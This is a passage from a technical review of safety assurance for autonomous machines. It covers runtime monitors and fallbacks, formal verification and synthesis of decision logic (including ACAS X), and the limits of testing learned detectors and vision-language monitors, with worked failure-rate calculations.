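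Römer and colleagues report the strongest of these results outside simulation, because they counted violations over repeated runs with a person in the workspace. Their guarantee still assumes a known limit on the error in measuring the person's position. Agarwal's physical trial is small, and someone carried the hazard by hand. Wilkinson and colleagues showed a real arm twice placing a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball got in its way. This demonstrates that the filter runs fast enough, but not how often it fails. None of the three gives a rate of dangerous failures per hour. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a simulated benchmark for the same kind of policy, acknowledges that simulation cannot fully reproduce physical contact, hardware delays or unpredictable human behaviour. Runtime assurance has a longer record outside the laboratory in fighter aircraft, where automatic ground collision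 avoidance takes over from a human pilot.

### The monitor's own perception

A monitor can keep the robot away only from what it detects. Agarwal measured how much protection depends on this, in a simulation where the hazard moves 30 cm away from its starting place:

| What the filter knows about the hazard | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Position at the start of the run only | 30.3% |
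| Shape from cameras, position tracked from video | 22.4% |
| Shape from cameras, true movement | 20.2% |
| True shape and movement | 18.4% |

In six of the 624 runs with the complete system, a language model named the wrong object at the start, so the filter protected that object and ignored the hazard. Overall collision rates did not reveal the problem. Collisions also continued when the filter had perfect information. The filter uses an approximate model of the arm's movement, and when it finds no safe command, it sends the policy's original one. Sending the original command may be acceptable in an experiment, but a safety function would have to default to a verified fallback.

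Wilkinson and colleagues use two lidars and two stereo cameras to map all occupied space without identifying the objects in it, and a filter keeps the robot arm out of that space. But the arm has to touch a banana and a bowl, so a learned detector finds them and the software deletes those regions from the map. If the detector drew its box around a hand, the filter would not keep the arm away from the hand.

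*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) takes the filter's target from signals inside the policy because a separate vision-language model is too slow to run in the control loop. The filter treats everything except the target as an obstacle, so it can respond to moving objects. But if the policy mistakes a hand for the object it should pick up, the filter will make the same mistake. Under the technical report on AI and functional safety, a monitor may use AI, but developers should justify how independent the monitor is of the system it monitors.

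A monitor can have independent perception without machine learning. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) give a self-driving car a monitor that detects obstacles by grouping lidar points according to their geometry. Earlier work proved that this method detects every obstacle taller than a certain height, which increases with distance. Engineers can use this to calculate the speed below which the car can always stop in time, much like the inspection robot's 0.8 m/s. The proof assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles.

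Simple perception leads a monitor to intervene unnecessarily. In the CARLA driving simulator, Bansal and colleagues made the learned driver ignore an obstacle by replaying commands it had given on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the driver hit it in all ten runs without the monitor and in none with the monitor. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no braking was necessary, and the driver completed every run without the monitor. With the monitor, it completed one run in ten, because the monitor could not tell which lane the obstacle was in and stopped the car.

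Their solution is to give the monitor the learned driver's lane detection. With this change, the car completed seven runs in ten. Safety standards normally prohibit a link like this. Bansal and colleagues accept it if neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector depends on the other's output, and they prove that a missed obstacle alone can't cause a collision. The proof does not cover a missed obstacle together with a lane error. For that case, they derive the chance of a system failure from three probabilities: *f*₁ that the lane error directly causes a failure, *f*₂ that the missed obstacle causes a failure if nothing intervenes, and *f*₃ that the lane error misleads the monitor. The right-hand column uses made-up values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5.

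| Arrangement | Chance of failure when both detectors are wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 92% |
| Monitor without lane information | *f*₁ | 20% |
| Monitor with learned lane information | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 56% |

Bansal and colleagues argue that relying on lane detection adds no new kind of assumption, because a car needs it to be correct anyway, just as it needs working brakes. The comparison is weak because manufacturers have failure data for brakes, and brakes do not usually fail because an obstacle is hard to see. The lane and obstacle detectors, however, use the same cameras and lidar, so glare or a dirty lens could cause errors in both at once.

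A monitor can also send information to the planner, which is less risky than the reverse. In a second simulator, the monitor sent the obstacle's location to a planner, which changed lanes in time to finish 29 of 39 runs. The monitor could still brake if the new path was unsafe, so the safety case did not have to rely on the planner.

### When stopping is not safe

All these monitors need a state in which the machine can safely remain. For the inspection robot, that is standing still. Hobbs and colleagues note that cars and drones that can land vertically may also be able to stop somewhere safe, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying and a spacecraft cannot stop. They suggest that the aircraft circle in clear air and the spacecraft enter a safe orbit. These are still fixed manoeuvres, so a monitor can calculate in advance whether the machine can reach one.

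The calculation is harder on a motorway. A car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind, so the backup may have to reach the hard shoulder. If a lane change takes five seconds, a vehicle approaching from behind 10 m/s faster gains 50 m, so the backup has to detect it from more than 50 m away. The backup also has to find the lane markings, choose a gap and check whether the shoulder is occupied. These tasks are much of what the planner does, and the monitor needs the same information to determine whether the manoeuvre is still possible.

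A walking humanoid robot has a similar problem. If the monitor cuts the power, the robot falls, possibly onto the person it should protect. A backup controller has to keep the robot balanced or lower it to the ground, which may require the robot to take a step. Where it can step depends on the floor and on who is nearby.

In both cases, the backup has to choose a manoeuvre from what it senses, without a person's approval, so the safety function now includes autonomous decision-making. This still helps the developer, because the backup has a smaller task than the planner. It only needs to get the car to a safe place rather than to its destination, and it can be slow and uncomfortable. But if the choice of manoeuvre prevents the collision, the developer has to justify that choice to the integrity level of the safety function.

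### Monitors that judge risk in context

Some monitors adjust their limits to the situation, which places them between a fixed stopping rule and a backup that plans its own manoeuvres. *Safety analysis of autonomous excavator functionality* (Seward, Pace and colleagues, 2000) describes a robotic excavator with a "safety manager", an autonomous module that sits at the centre of the control system and is responsible for all aspects of operational safety. A fixed limit suits excavation badly because the bucket has to touch soil but must not touch a gas pipe, and swinging the arm may be safe until someone walks behind the machine. Seward and colleagues used a hazard analysis early in the design to help specify the safety manager, so their work shows how such a module can be specified but doesn't measure how many accidents it prevents.

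Dynamic risk management generalizes this idea. The machine estimates its current risk while it runs and changes its speed, distances or permitted actions accordingly. The inspection robot might pass a closed door at full speed and slow down for an open one. This loses less time than treating every door as open, but the robot can cause harm by underestimating the risk. If it classifies an open door as closed, it will reach the technician too fast to stop. The developer therefore needs evidence that both the risk estimate and the brakes are reliable.

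Conditional safety certificates leave less to judge at run time. Engineers work out in advance what the machine may do under each set of conditions, and the machine checks only which conditions hold. A certificate for the inspection robot could come directly from the stopping-distance formula, with braking at 2 m/s² on a dry floor and 1 m/s² on a wet one:

| Reliable sensing range | Speed limit, dry floor | Speed limit, wet floor |
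|---|---|---|
| 0.55 m or more | 1.0 m/s | 0.79 m/s |
| 0.40 m to 0.55 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.64 m/s |
| Less than 0.40 m, or unknown | Stop | Stop |

An assessor can check every entry before the robot enters service. The robot still needs trustworthy evidence that the floor is dry, but without it the robot can treat the floor as wet. A similar certificate for the car on the motorway could state when the car may use the hard shoulder, slow down in its lane or continue to the next exit. The car also needs rules for choosing between two of these actions when the conditions for both hold, and for choosing the least dangerous action when none of the conditions hold. The developer has to show that those rules always select a permitted action when one exists.

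## Decision logic whose behaviour can be proved

If a robot chooses its actions by explicit rules, and the rules distinguish a limited number of situations, a computer can check what the robot would do in every one of them. The developer can then prove that the rules always select a permitted action, so the safety claim can rely partly on the robot's decisions. Method 2 for the pond robot depends on such a proof.

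### Beliefs, goals and plans

Many rule-based agents follow the belief-desire-intention model. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) uses it for robots and satellites. A belief is a statement that the program stores about the world, such as "obstacle ahead", and it may be wrong. A desire, or goal, is a state that the program should bring about. An intention is a goal that the program is pursuing. Plans connect beliefs, goals and intentions. Each plan has a trigger, such as a new goal; a guard, which is a condition on the beliefs; and a body, which lists what to do.

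One example is a robot that searches a collapsed building for survivors. The building is a grid of squares, and the robot's goal is to be able to leave. If any squares are unchecked, one plan sends the robot to the next one. If its sensors detect a person, another plan sends the person's location to a second robot, which lifts rubble.

A separate program has to convert the numbers from sensors into beliefs, which are either true or false. In a satellite that Dennis and colleagues also studied, for example, the program turns a drop in fuel pressure into the belief that a thruster is broken. The conversion loses detail, but it makes an exhaustive check feasible, because the belief has only two possible values while pressure has infinitely many.

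### Sixteen combinations and three rules

Suppose the plant-room inspection robot has four beliefs: there is an obstacle ahead, a person is near, the left side is clear, and the right side is clear. Each is true or false, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The robot has three rules:

1. If there is an obstacle ahead and a person is near, stop.
2. If there is an obstacle ahead, nobody is near and a side is clear, steer to that side, preferring the left.
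3. If there is no obstacle ahead, drive on.

The developer wants to prove that whenever the robot believes there is an obstacle ahead, its next action is to stop or steer away. In temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, the property is:

□ (**B** obstacle → ○ (**A** stop ∨ **A** steer))

The square means "at every moment", **B** means that the robot believes something, the arrow means "if so, then", the circle means "at the next moment", **A** means that the robot takes an action, and ∨ means "or". Going through the combinations gives this result:

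| Obstacle ahead | Person near | Left clear | Right clear | Combinations | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Either | 8 | Drive on |
| Yes | Yes | Either | Either | 4 | Stop |
| Yes | No | Yes | Either | 2 | Steer left |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | 1 | Steer right |
| Yes | No | No | No | 1 | No rule applies |

In the last row, the robot faces an obstacle with nobody near and no way round. No rule applies, so the motors keep following their last command, which was to drive forward. A tester could easily miss this, because each rule looks sensible and 15 of the 16 combinations work.

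The developer can fix the first rule by changing it to "if there is an obstacle ahead, and either a person is near or neither side is clear, stop". The robot then stops in five combinations and steers in three, and the property holds in all 16.

A person can check 16 combinations by hand, but each extra belief doubles the number, so 20 beliefs give more than a million. An agent that remembers its past actions is even harder to check, because its next action can also depend on the order in which its beliefs changed.

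### Checking the program itself

Most model checkers work on a simplified description of a system, so somebody has to show that the description matches the program. The MCAPL framework (Model-checking Agent Programming Languages) avoids this step by running the agent's actual code. Its checker, AJPF, is a customised version of Java PathFinder, a tool for verifying Java programs. Dennis and colleagues describe how it works:

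1. The agent's program runs in an interpreter written in Java, on a special virtual machine that can save the state of the program and return to it.
2. When the program asks for information from its sensors, a stand-in for the outside world supplies a random choice from the beliefs that could result.
3. At each random choice, the checker follows one possibility, then goes back and follows the others.
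4. The checker compares every run with the property, and a run that breaks it serves as a counterexample.

The checker tries every combination of inputs that the developer has allowed, so nobody has to predict how the world will behave. However, checking a program this way is typically much slower than checking a simplified model.

Dennis and colleagues applied the method to software for small satellites that fly in formation. The agent had to move its satellite into position and switch fuel lines if a thruster lost pressure. Each proof covered only the inputs listed for it:

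| What they proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| With working thrusters, the agent eventually believes that it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| The same, if one named thruster can fail and switching its fuel line always repairs it | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| If any of three thrusters can fail, the agent eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes |
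| A lead agent moves four satellites from a square into a line, if they all respond | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

The proofs also assume that the satellite's planning software produces a plan when the agent asks for one, and most assume that the plan works when carried out. They ran on an ordinary laptop of the time. The running time is not proportional to the number of states, because some states take much more reasoning to generate than others. The group could not extend the second proof to failures in all three thrusters, because the structure the checker had to build became too large.

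The best evidence for the method is that it found mistakes testing had missed. The satellite software already worked on physical test models and in simulations with inserted hardware faults. Model checking then exposed mistakes in cases where information changed unusually fast. In one, a thruster was reported broken after the agent had already abandoned the manoeuvre. In another, a thruster was reported broken again just after the agent had repaired it. The developers added plans to handle both cases.

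*A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) uses the same agent language, Gwendolen, and the same checker for a road vehicle.

### Computing the rules from a hazard analysis

People wrote the satellite's rules and then verified them. In controller synthesis, engineers instead describe the machine, the hazards and the available responses, and an algorithm works out which response to use in each state.

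*From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2018) begins with a model called a risk structure. Each hazard in it is inactive, active, mitigated in one of several ways, or has already contributed to an accident. Each state of the model records the condition of every hazard. Two kinds of action connect the states: endangerments, such as a sensor failing, and mitigations, such as handing control to the driver. Engineers can attach a probability to any action, a cost to each mitigation and a severity to each accident.

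The algorithm builds the structure in rounds. For each state it has reached, it adds the endangerments that are technically possible there, and then the mitigations. It deletes unreachable states and repeats until it has considered every identified hazard in every state. While the vehicle drives, a planner continuously searches the structure for the lowest-risk mitigation path. The target is the safest state that mitigations can still reach, which is not necessarily a stop.

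Gleirscher and Kugele's example is a car on autopilot leaving a tunnel at 30 to 90 km/h with a crossing ahead. If an autopilot sensor fails, the car can fall back on ordinary lane keeping and cruise control or hand over to the driver. If the lane-keeping software fails too, a fast collision becomes possible. If the driver has also looked away, handing over is a poor choice, and the model includes a warning combined with a normal stop. They give no measured results. Their planner can respond only to hazards already identified, and it depends on estimates of how likely each mitigation is to work. In *Risk Structures* (2019), Gleirscher develops the idea into an algebra for combining models of separate hazards, but he mostly leaves probabilities for later work.

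Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, turned the approach into a working tool chain. Their case is a factory cell where an operator shares a workbench with a robot arm that carries parts to a spot welder. A laser range finder and a light barrier detect people. The engineers supply:

- the steps of the work and what each participant can do
- the hazardous events, such as an operator standing close to the active welder
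- the possible responses, such as switching off the welder, limiting the arm's force or telling the operator to leave
- probabilities, including a 5% chance that the range finder misses someone who enters, and a 20% chance of an accident if nothing deals with the hazard in time

A program called YAP translates these inputs into a Markov decision process, a model in which several actions are possible in each state and each action leads to possible next states with stated probabilities. PRISM, a model checker for systems with probabilities, then searches for the policy, an assignment of an action to every state, that scores best on criteria such as productivity, disruption and risk. When an operator is close to the welder, for example, the policy might be to stop the cell, ask the operator to leave and restart the work once the area is clear.

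Gleirscher and Calinescu added hazardous events to the model one at a time. For every unsafe state that the controller had detected, they calculated the chance of returning to safety without an accident. The last two columns show the lowest chance in any such state:

| Hazardous events | States in the model | Lowest chance, optimised for the controller's effort and nuisance | Lowest chance, optimised for productivity |
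|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 322 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 930 | 95% | 0% |
| 4 | 7,675 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 21,281 | 100% | 0% |
| 7 | 21,670 | 100% | 0% |

PRISM needed at most 54 seconds for any of the policies, so the method was fast enough for a cell of this size. The last column shows how much the result depends on the criterion. When the goal was productivity, the search counted neither accidents nor interventions against a policy, so some policies contained a state from which an accident was certain. A developer therefore has to verify the policy after synthesis, as Gleirscher and Calinescu do, and an assessor has to examine the scoring as well as the result.

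The figure of 100% also applies only once the controller has detected the hazard, so it excludes the 5% of entries that the range finder misses. All the probabilities were best guesses, because the researchers had no data from the factory.

Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2022), in *Verified synthesis of optimal safety controllers for human-robot collaboration*, went further and translated the controllers into executable code. They tested the code with randomised scenarios in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell, because Covid-19 restrictions kept them from using the real cell. They report high freedom from accidents and more useful work from the cell.

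Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, did the same for a robot arm on a wheeled base that moves between machines in a research workshop. When the robot's path brings it close to the operator, the controller can stop, slow down or take a detour. For one of the movements, the team assigned these scores:

| Response | Delay | Risk |
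|---|---|---|
| Stop | 20 | 0 |
| Slow down | 13 | 2 |
| Detour | 15 | 1 |

The controller chooses its response at random, and synthesis sets the probability of each response. The search tries every combination of probabilities in steps of 0.2 and keeps those that no other combination beats on both delay and risk. For example, stopping 40% of the time and slowing down 60% of the time gives an average delay of 15.8 and an average risk of 1.2. Always taking the detour gives a lower delay and a lower risk, so the search can discard this mixture. An assessor might object to a controller that chooses at random whether to stop for a person, and could require the search to consider only fixed responses. The scores and hazard probabilities in this study were assumed values.

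### ACAS X and aircraft collision avoidance

The fullest example of computed decision logic in a safety role is ACAS X, a family of systems that prevent collisions between aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored it, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory did much of the development. Its predecessor, TCAS II, follows rules that people wrote and tuned by hand. For ACAS X, the developers modelled how aircraft move, assigned a penalty to each undesirable outcome, and had a computer work out the best advice for every situation.

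In the airliner version, a situation consists of the height difference between the two aircraft, their climb rates, the time until they come close horizontally, and any advice already in force. A near collision has a very high cost. Alerts and changes of advice have small ones, because a system that alarmed pilots needlessly would lose their trust. The computer starts from the moment of closest approach and works backwards. For each advisory *a* in each state *s*, it calculates:

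*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *c* is the immediate cost, and *P* is the probability that the next state is *s*′. The last term is the cost of the best advisory in that state. The results go into a large table.

In flight, the sensors do not give the exact state, so the system averages the cost of each action over the states that the readings allow, weighted by their probability. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the other aircraft will pass above with 80% probability and below with 20%. Climbing costs 100 in the first case and 2 in the second, descending costs 2 and 100, and giving no advice costs 60 in both. The average costs are 80.4 for climbing, 21.6 for descending and 60 for no advice, so the system tells the pilot to descend.

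A reviewer can look up any entry in the table but cannot easily see why it has that value. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore worked from the physics of flight in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They used a theorem prover to establish the positions and speeds from which each piece of advice is safe, under stated assumptions about how both aircraft fly. They compared these regions with the advice in a development version of ACAS X and found conflicts that the developers could examine before the system entered service.

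ACAS Xu, the version for large uncrewed aircraft, also advises turns. An early table for it took up more than two gigabytes, too much for some avionics, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in about three megabytes. These networks are learned, but small enough to analyse exhaustively. Each has 300 internal nodes, and each node either passes on its input or outputs zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that searches the on-off patterns of these nodes without trying every pattern separately. The paper proves, for example, that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. It also reports an input at which a network's advice was inconsistent with the table.

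Properties like these concern the advice at a single moment, whereas a collision depends on a whole sequence of advice and movement. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole sequence. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory, and another aircraft that flies straight, but still found encounters that end in a collision. A network can therefore satisfy many verified properties and still fail to prevent collisions.

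The networks remained prototypes. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposed a compromise that combines networks with a safety net made from parts of the table. RTCA, an American avionics standards body, published standards for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2018, for ACAS Xu in 2020 and for a small-drone version in 2022. Manufacturers can have ACAS Xa equipment approved under an FAA technical standard order, but most airliners still carry TCAS II. Developers rely mainly on very large numbers of simulated encounters and on flight tests to show that ACAS X is safe, and the proofs add to that evidence.

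### What a proof leaves open

A proof about an agent's decisions starts from the agent's beliefs, so Dennis and colleagues replace the claim that nothing bad ever happens with the claim that the agent never believes something bad is happening. For the search robot, they proved that it either believes it has found a person or eventually believes it has visited every square of a three-by-three grid. To conclude that it will find the person, they had to assume that the sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. If the person can move, the conclusion no longer follows, because the robot and the person may never be in the same square at the same time.

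This is both a strength and a limitation of the method. The assumptions appear in the theorem, where an assessor can challenge them, whereas in a model of the whole robot and its surroundings they may be hard to find in the code. But somebody still has to show that the robot's beliefs are usually right, which is difficult when a trained classifier produces them.

The property may also be too weak. The inspection robot's property requires the robot to stop or steer when it believes there is an obstacle ahead. If a programming error made the robot steer left whenever the right side was clear, the property would still hold while the robot drove into a wall. The developer needs a second property requiring the robot to steer only toward a side it believes is clear. A robot that turns back and forth in a corner for ever satisfies both properties, so a third must require it to eventually get clear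 or stop. The list of properties has to come from the hazard analysis, since model checking cannot produce it.

A property that something "eventually" happens sets no deadline, and AJPF's property language has no clock with which to set one. Dennis and colleagues assumed that the satellite agent reasons instantly. Anderson and Dennis mention UPPAAL, which can check deadlines, but only on a model. Gleirscher and Calinescu point out that a controller that checks for hazards one after another needs enough time in each cycle for all the checks. If seven checks took 10 milliseconds each, an inspection robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 7 cm before it finished them.

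A proof also does not give a failure rate. The specification suggested earlier allows the inspection robot's steering at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Proving the rules correct removes one source of failure, but dangerous failures in the scanner, the computer, the motors and the conversion of readings into beliefs still count towards that limit. If the robot wrongly believed that a side was clear once in 1,000 hours, and each such mistake caused a collision, its failure rate would be 500 times the limit even with perfect rules. Dennis and colleagues accept that plans will not always succeed in practice, and suggest combining model checking with probabilistic results to estimate how reliable an agent is.

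### From proved rules to code on the robot

The proof also has to hold for the program as it runs on the robot's own computer. AJPF checks the agent's code on a special virtual machine, but the robot runs it on a different one, and the proof does not cover the robot's operating system or processor. Synthesis has a similar gap, because its proof is about a policy that somebody then has to turn into code. Gleirscher and Peleska (2021) argue in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* that verified synthesis still needs rigorous testing. They generate the controller's code and a test reference from the same selected behaviour. They then use the reference to derive a complete test suite, which is designed to show that the code on the control computer behaves the same way as the reference. The paper describes work in progress, and the tests cannot reveal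 a mistake in the original model of the people and machines.

Progress since 2023 on tools for safety-critical use appears modest. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) still describes MCAPL as a set of Java tools built on Java PathFinder. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) covers another agent language and deals with agents that have many goals, which earlier model checkers for agents had not specifically addressed. Researchers can therefore verify a wider range of agents, but a developer on a nuclear site would also need evidence that the checker itself is trustworthy.

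For a small protective agent, the developer may not need some of these tools. Anderson and Dennis note that rules like these can generally be converted into a decision tree, although the rules are more compact and easier to read. The developer could write the tree in a language that already has tools for safety work. For C, these include CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output preserves the meaning of the source code.

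If the agent has no memory, the developer can also test every combination of beliefs on the robot's own computer. The inspection robot has 16 combinations. An agent with 20 beliefs has 1,048,576, which would take less than 18 minutes to test at 1,000 per second. The tests would check the rules, the compiler's output and the computer together, and the developer could measure the response time in each one. If the agent remembers earlier events, the developer must also test sequences of events, such as the one in which the satellite's thruster failed again after a repair.

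## Learned components and the size of claim that evidence can support

The safety of a rule such as "steer left if the left side is clear" depends on correctly detecting whether that side is clear. On many robots a trained detector does this, and nobody can list the rules it follows. Engineers have exhaustively analysed very small networks, such as the ones for ACAS Xu, but they can't do this for a large network that interprets camera images. Its developer has to rely mostly on tests, and the number of tests limits how strong a safety claim they can support.

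### Why a trained detector resists a claim

Suppose the plant-room inspection robot has a camera and a network trained to detect people. The developer wants to claim risk reduction for stopping the robot whenever someone is in its path.

Nobody can define "someone" completely, as with the requirement to detect every pedestrian, so the training pictures take the place of a specification. According to the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, a model will be wrong about important cases missing from its training data. Adding data does not always help, because extra examples of common cases can bias the model against rare ones.

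A detector's failures also cluster. Suppose the robot's detector never misses anyone in normal light but misses half the people in near-darkness, where 2% of encounters happen. Its average miss rate is 1%, but the risk is zero in normal light and 50% in near-darkness. If a lamp burns out, the robot may miss the same technician every evening until someone replaces the lamp.

The miss rate can change after deployment even if the software doesn't. If the site switches off half its lamps and a fifth of encounters now happen in near-darkness, the miss rate rises from 1% to 10%. New uniforms or a scratched lens could have a similar effect. The developer can retrain the network to cope, but that produces a different network, which the old tests didn't cover.

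A learned policy, which chooses the robot's movements, is even harder to test than a detector because its choices change what the camera sees next. A developer can run a new detector on old recordings and compare its answers with the correct ones. But a recording made with the old policy doesn't show where the new one would have taken the robot, so the developer needs a simulator or fresh runs for every version.

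### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

The car industry has a specification for these problems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It covers the whole life of an AI system:

1. Derive safety requirements for the AI system, including the range of inputs it must handle and limits on its wrong outputs.
2. Choose the model, the architecture and the development methods.
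3. Specify, build and check the datasets.
4. Test the AI component, then the system around it, both in simulation and physically.
5. Analyse the causes of errors, using the test results.
6. Collect data in service, keep re-evaluating the safety argument, and approve the system again after retraining.

The third step treats a dataset much like a piece of equipment, with its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance. For the inspection robot, the developer might require pictures of people in six kinds of clothing, four postures, five levels of light and three degrees of concealment. An assessor can then check whether the dataset includes all 360 combinations. Even a dataset of a million pictures would fail this check if none of them showed a person crouching in the dark.

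ISO sets out principles for building a safety argument for each project, but does not give a number of pictures or an acceptable miss rate. It states that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible, because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. A developer who follows the principles has a better-organised case, but still has to justify the figure in its top-level claim. The principles are also useful outside the car industry. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, uses the specification's machine-learning life cycle to outline how developers could build a dependable person detector for factories.

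### Unfamiliar inputs and unreliable confidence

A developer can add a check that flags pictures unlike the training data, so that the robot stops instead of acting on the detector's output. One method compares the network's internal signals with those that the training pictures produced. Another runs several networks and checks whether their outputs differ. The simplest treats a low score for the network's top answer as a warning. EASA discusses such checks for a learned system that detects other aircraft.

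If the check flagged 90% of the near-dark pictures, the inspection robot's miss rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, a large improvement for little extra hardware. However, the developer needs evidence for the 90%, and can test the check only on unfamiliar inputs that somebody thought of. Someone who thinks of darkness, steam and fancy dress may not think of a technician carrying a mirror, and good results on the first three don't show how the check would handle the mirror.

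Confidence scores have a similar weakness. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. If it reports 90% for 1,000 pictures and is right about only 700, the gap is 20 percentage points. Researchers often average these gaps over all the pictures, which can hide the cases that matter. If the detector is overconfident by 40 points in near-darkness, where the robot takes 2% of its pictures, this adds at most 0.8 points to the average.

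### Vision-language models as safety monitors

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and responds in text. Such models are trained on a wide range of images, so researchers hope they will recognise dangers that a specialised detector was not trained to recognise. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 25 recordings of robots moving through buildings and outdoor crowds. The models had to label each of 34,912 moments as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Depending on the robot, "unsafe" meant that it had touched something or come within 35 to 60 centimetres of a person or obstacle.

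The highest accuracy was 73.4%, but a program that labelled every moment "safe" would have scored 71.6%, because that share of the moments was safe. None of the 96 combinations of model and input recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe moments, or about 15 out of 1,419. In one of the most accurate combinations, the model Qwen recognised 92% of the safe moments, 31% of the potentially unsafe ones and none of the unsafe ones. Adding readings from the robot's lidar and wheels raised the figure for potentially unsafe moments to 50%.

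The test put the models at a disadvantage in some respects, because they were fairly small, had no training for this task, and were not given the distances that defined "unsafe". They may also have labelled some unsafe moments "potentially unsafe", which could still be enough to slow a robot down. A larger or specially trained model might do much better. The result is still a good reason to reject overall accuracy as evidence for a safety function, since the function has to work in the 4% of moments that barely affect the average.

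Qwen tended to be more confident when it was right. The reverse was true of InternVL when it received long sequences of pictures, with a correlation of about −0.5 between confidence and correctness. A robot that used InternVL's answers only when it was confident would have selected the worst ones. Adding lidar and wheel readings to the same sequences made the correlation slightly positive, so a developer would have to recheck it after any change to the inputs.

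A correct warning can also come too late. Farooq and colleagues count a warning as actionable only if it leaves the robot time to react and brake, with some margin, and isn't so early that it is useless. On this measure InternVL did better than the other models in several configurations, although it was the least accurate overall. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey, notes that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may allow the collision to happen. The inspection robot needs 0.55 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, so a monitor that took a second to respond would nearly triple the distance to 1.55 metres.

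*RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors together with the response each alarm triggers, using 1,562 runs of learned robot policies and 128,340 alternative continuations of those runs. Some monitors that scored well on detection and timing turned out not to be worth acting on once the evaluation included false alarms, the rarity of real failures and the drawbacks of intervening. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) presents a learned failure detector as one safeguard among others, "rather than a standalone guarantee", which seems to be as much as the evidence can support for now.

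### Counting failure-free tests

A developer who does want to claim a figure for a detector can work out how many tests it takes. Suppose the detector fails on each demand with probability *p*. If the demands are independent, the chance that it passes *n* of them in a row is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The developer wants this chance to be at most 5%, so that a detector as bad as *p* would seldom pass. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

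*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure probability of 0.1, *n* is 28.4, so the developer needs 29 demands without a failure. When *p* is small, *n* is close to 3/*p*.

For a function that works continuously, the developer counts hours instead. If dangerous failures happen at a rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). This falls to 5% when *T* is about 3/*λ*. The table applies both formulas to the highest failure figure allowed at each safety integrity level.

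| Level | Failure probability per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one robot running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years |

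A small team can stage 299 encounters with a person in a week or two, but collecting 340 years of operating hours would take nearly three and a half years even with 100 robots. The specification suggested earlier for the inspection robot's steering allows 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which would take 1.5 million failure-free hours to confirm. A detector that acts only rarely is therefore much easier to test than a policy that steers all day, even if both carry the same SIL, though passing the tests would not be enough to earn that SIL.

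Even a detector that misses one person in 200, half the target rate of 0.01, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 demands without a miss. If the developer plans in advance to allow one miss, the trial needs 473 demands. If the developer finds the cause of the miss and retrains the network, the count restarts from zero.

### What the count assumes

The formula works only if the tests resemble real use, each one is independent of the others, and the system stays the same.

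When failures cluster, the hardest condition to meet is that the test demands resemble real ones. In the near-darkness example, a team that stages all 299 encounters with the lights on will find no failures and will claim a failure probability below 0.01, even though the robot misses half the people it encounters in near-darkness. The developer could test each of the 360 combinations of clothing, posture, light and concealment separately. Showing a failure probability below 0.1 in each would take 10,440 failure-free demands in total, and showing one below 0.01 would take 107,640. Even then, the tests would cover only the categories someone had chosen, which leave out cases such as the technician with the mirror.

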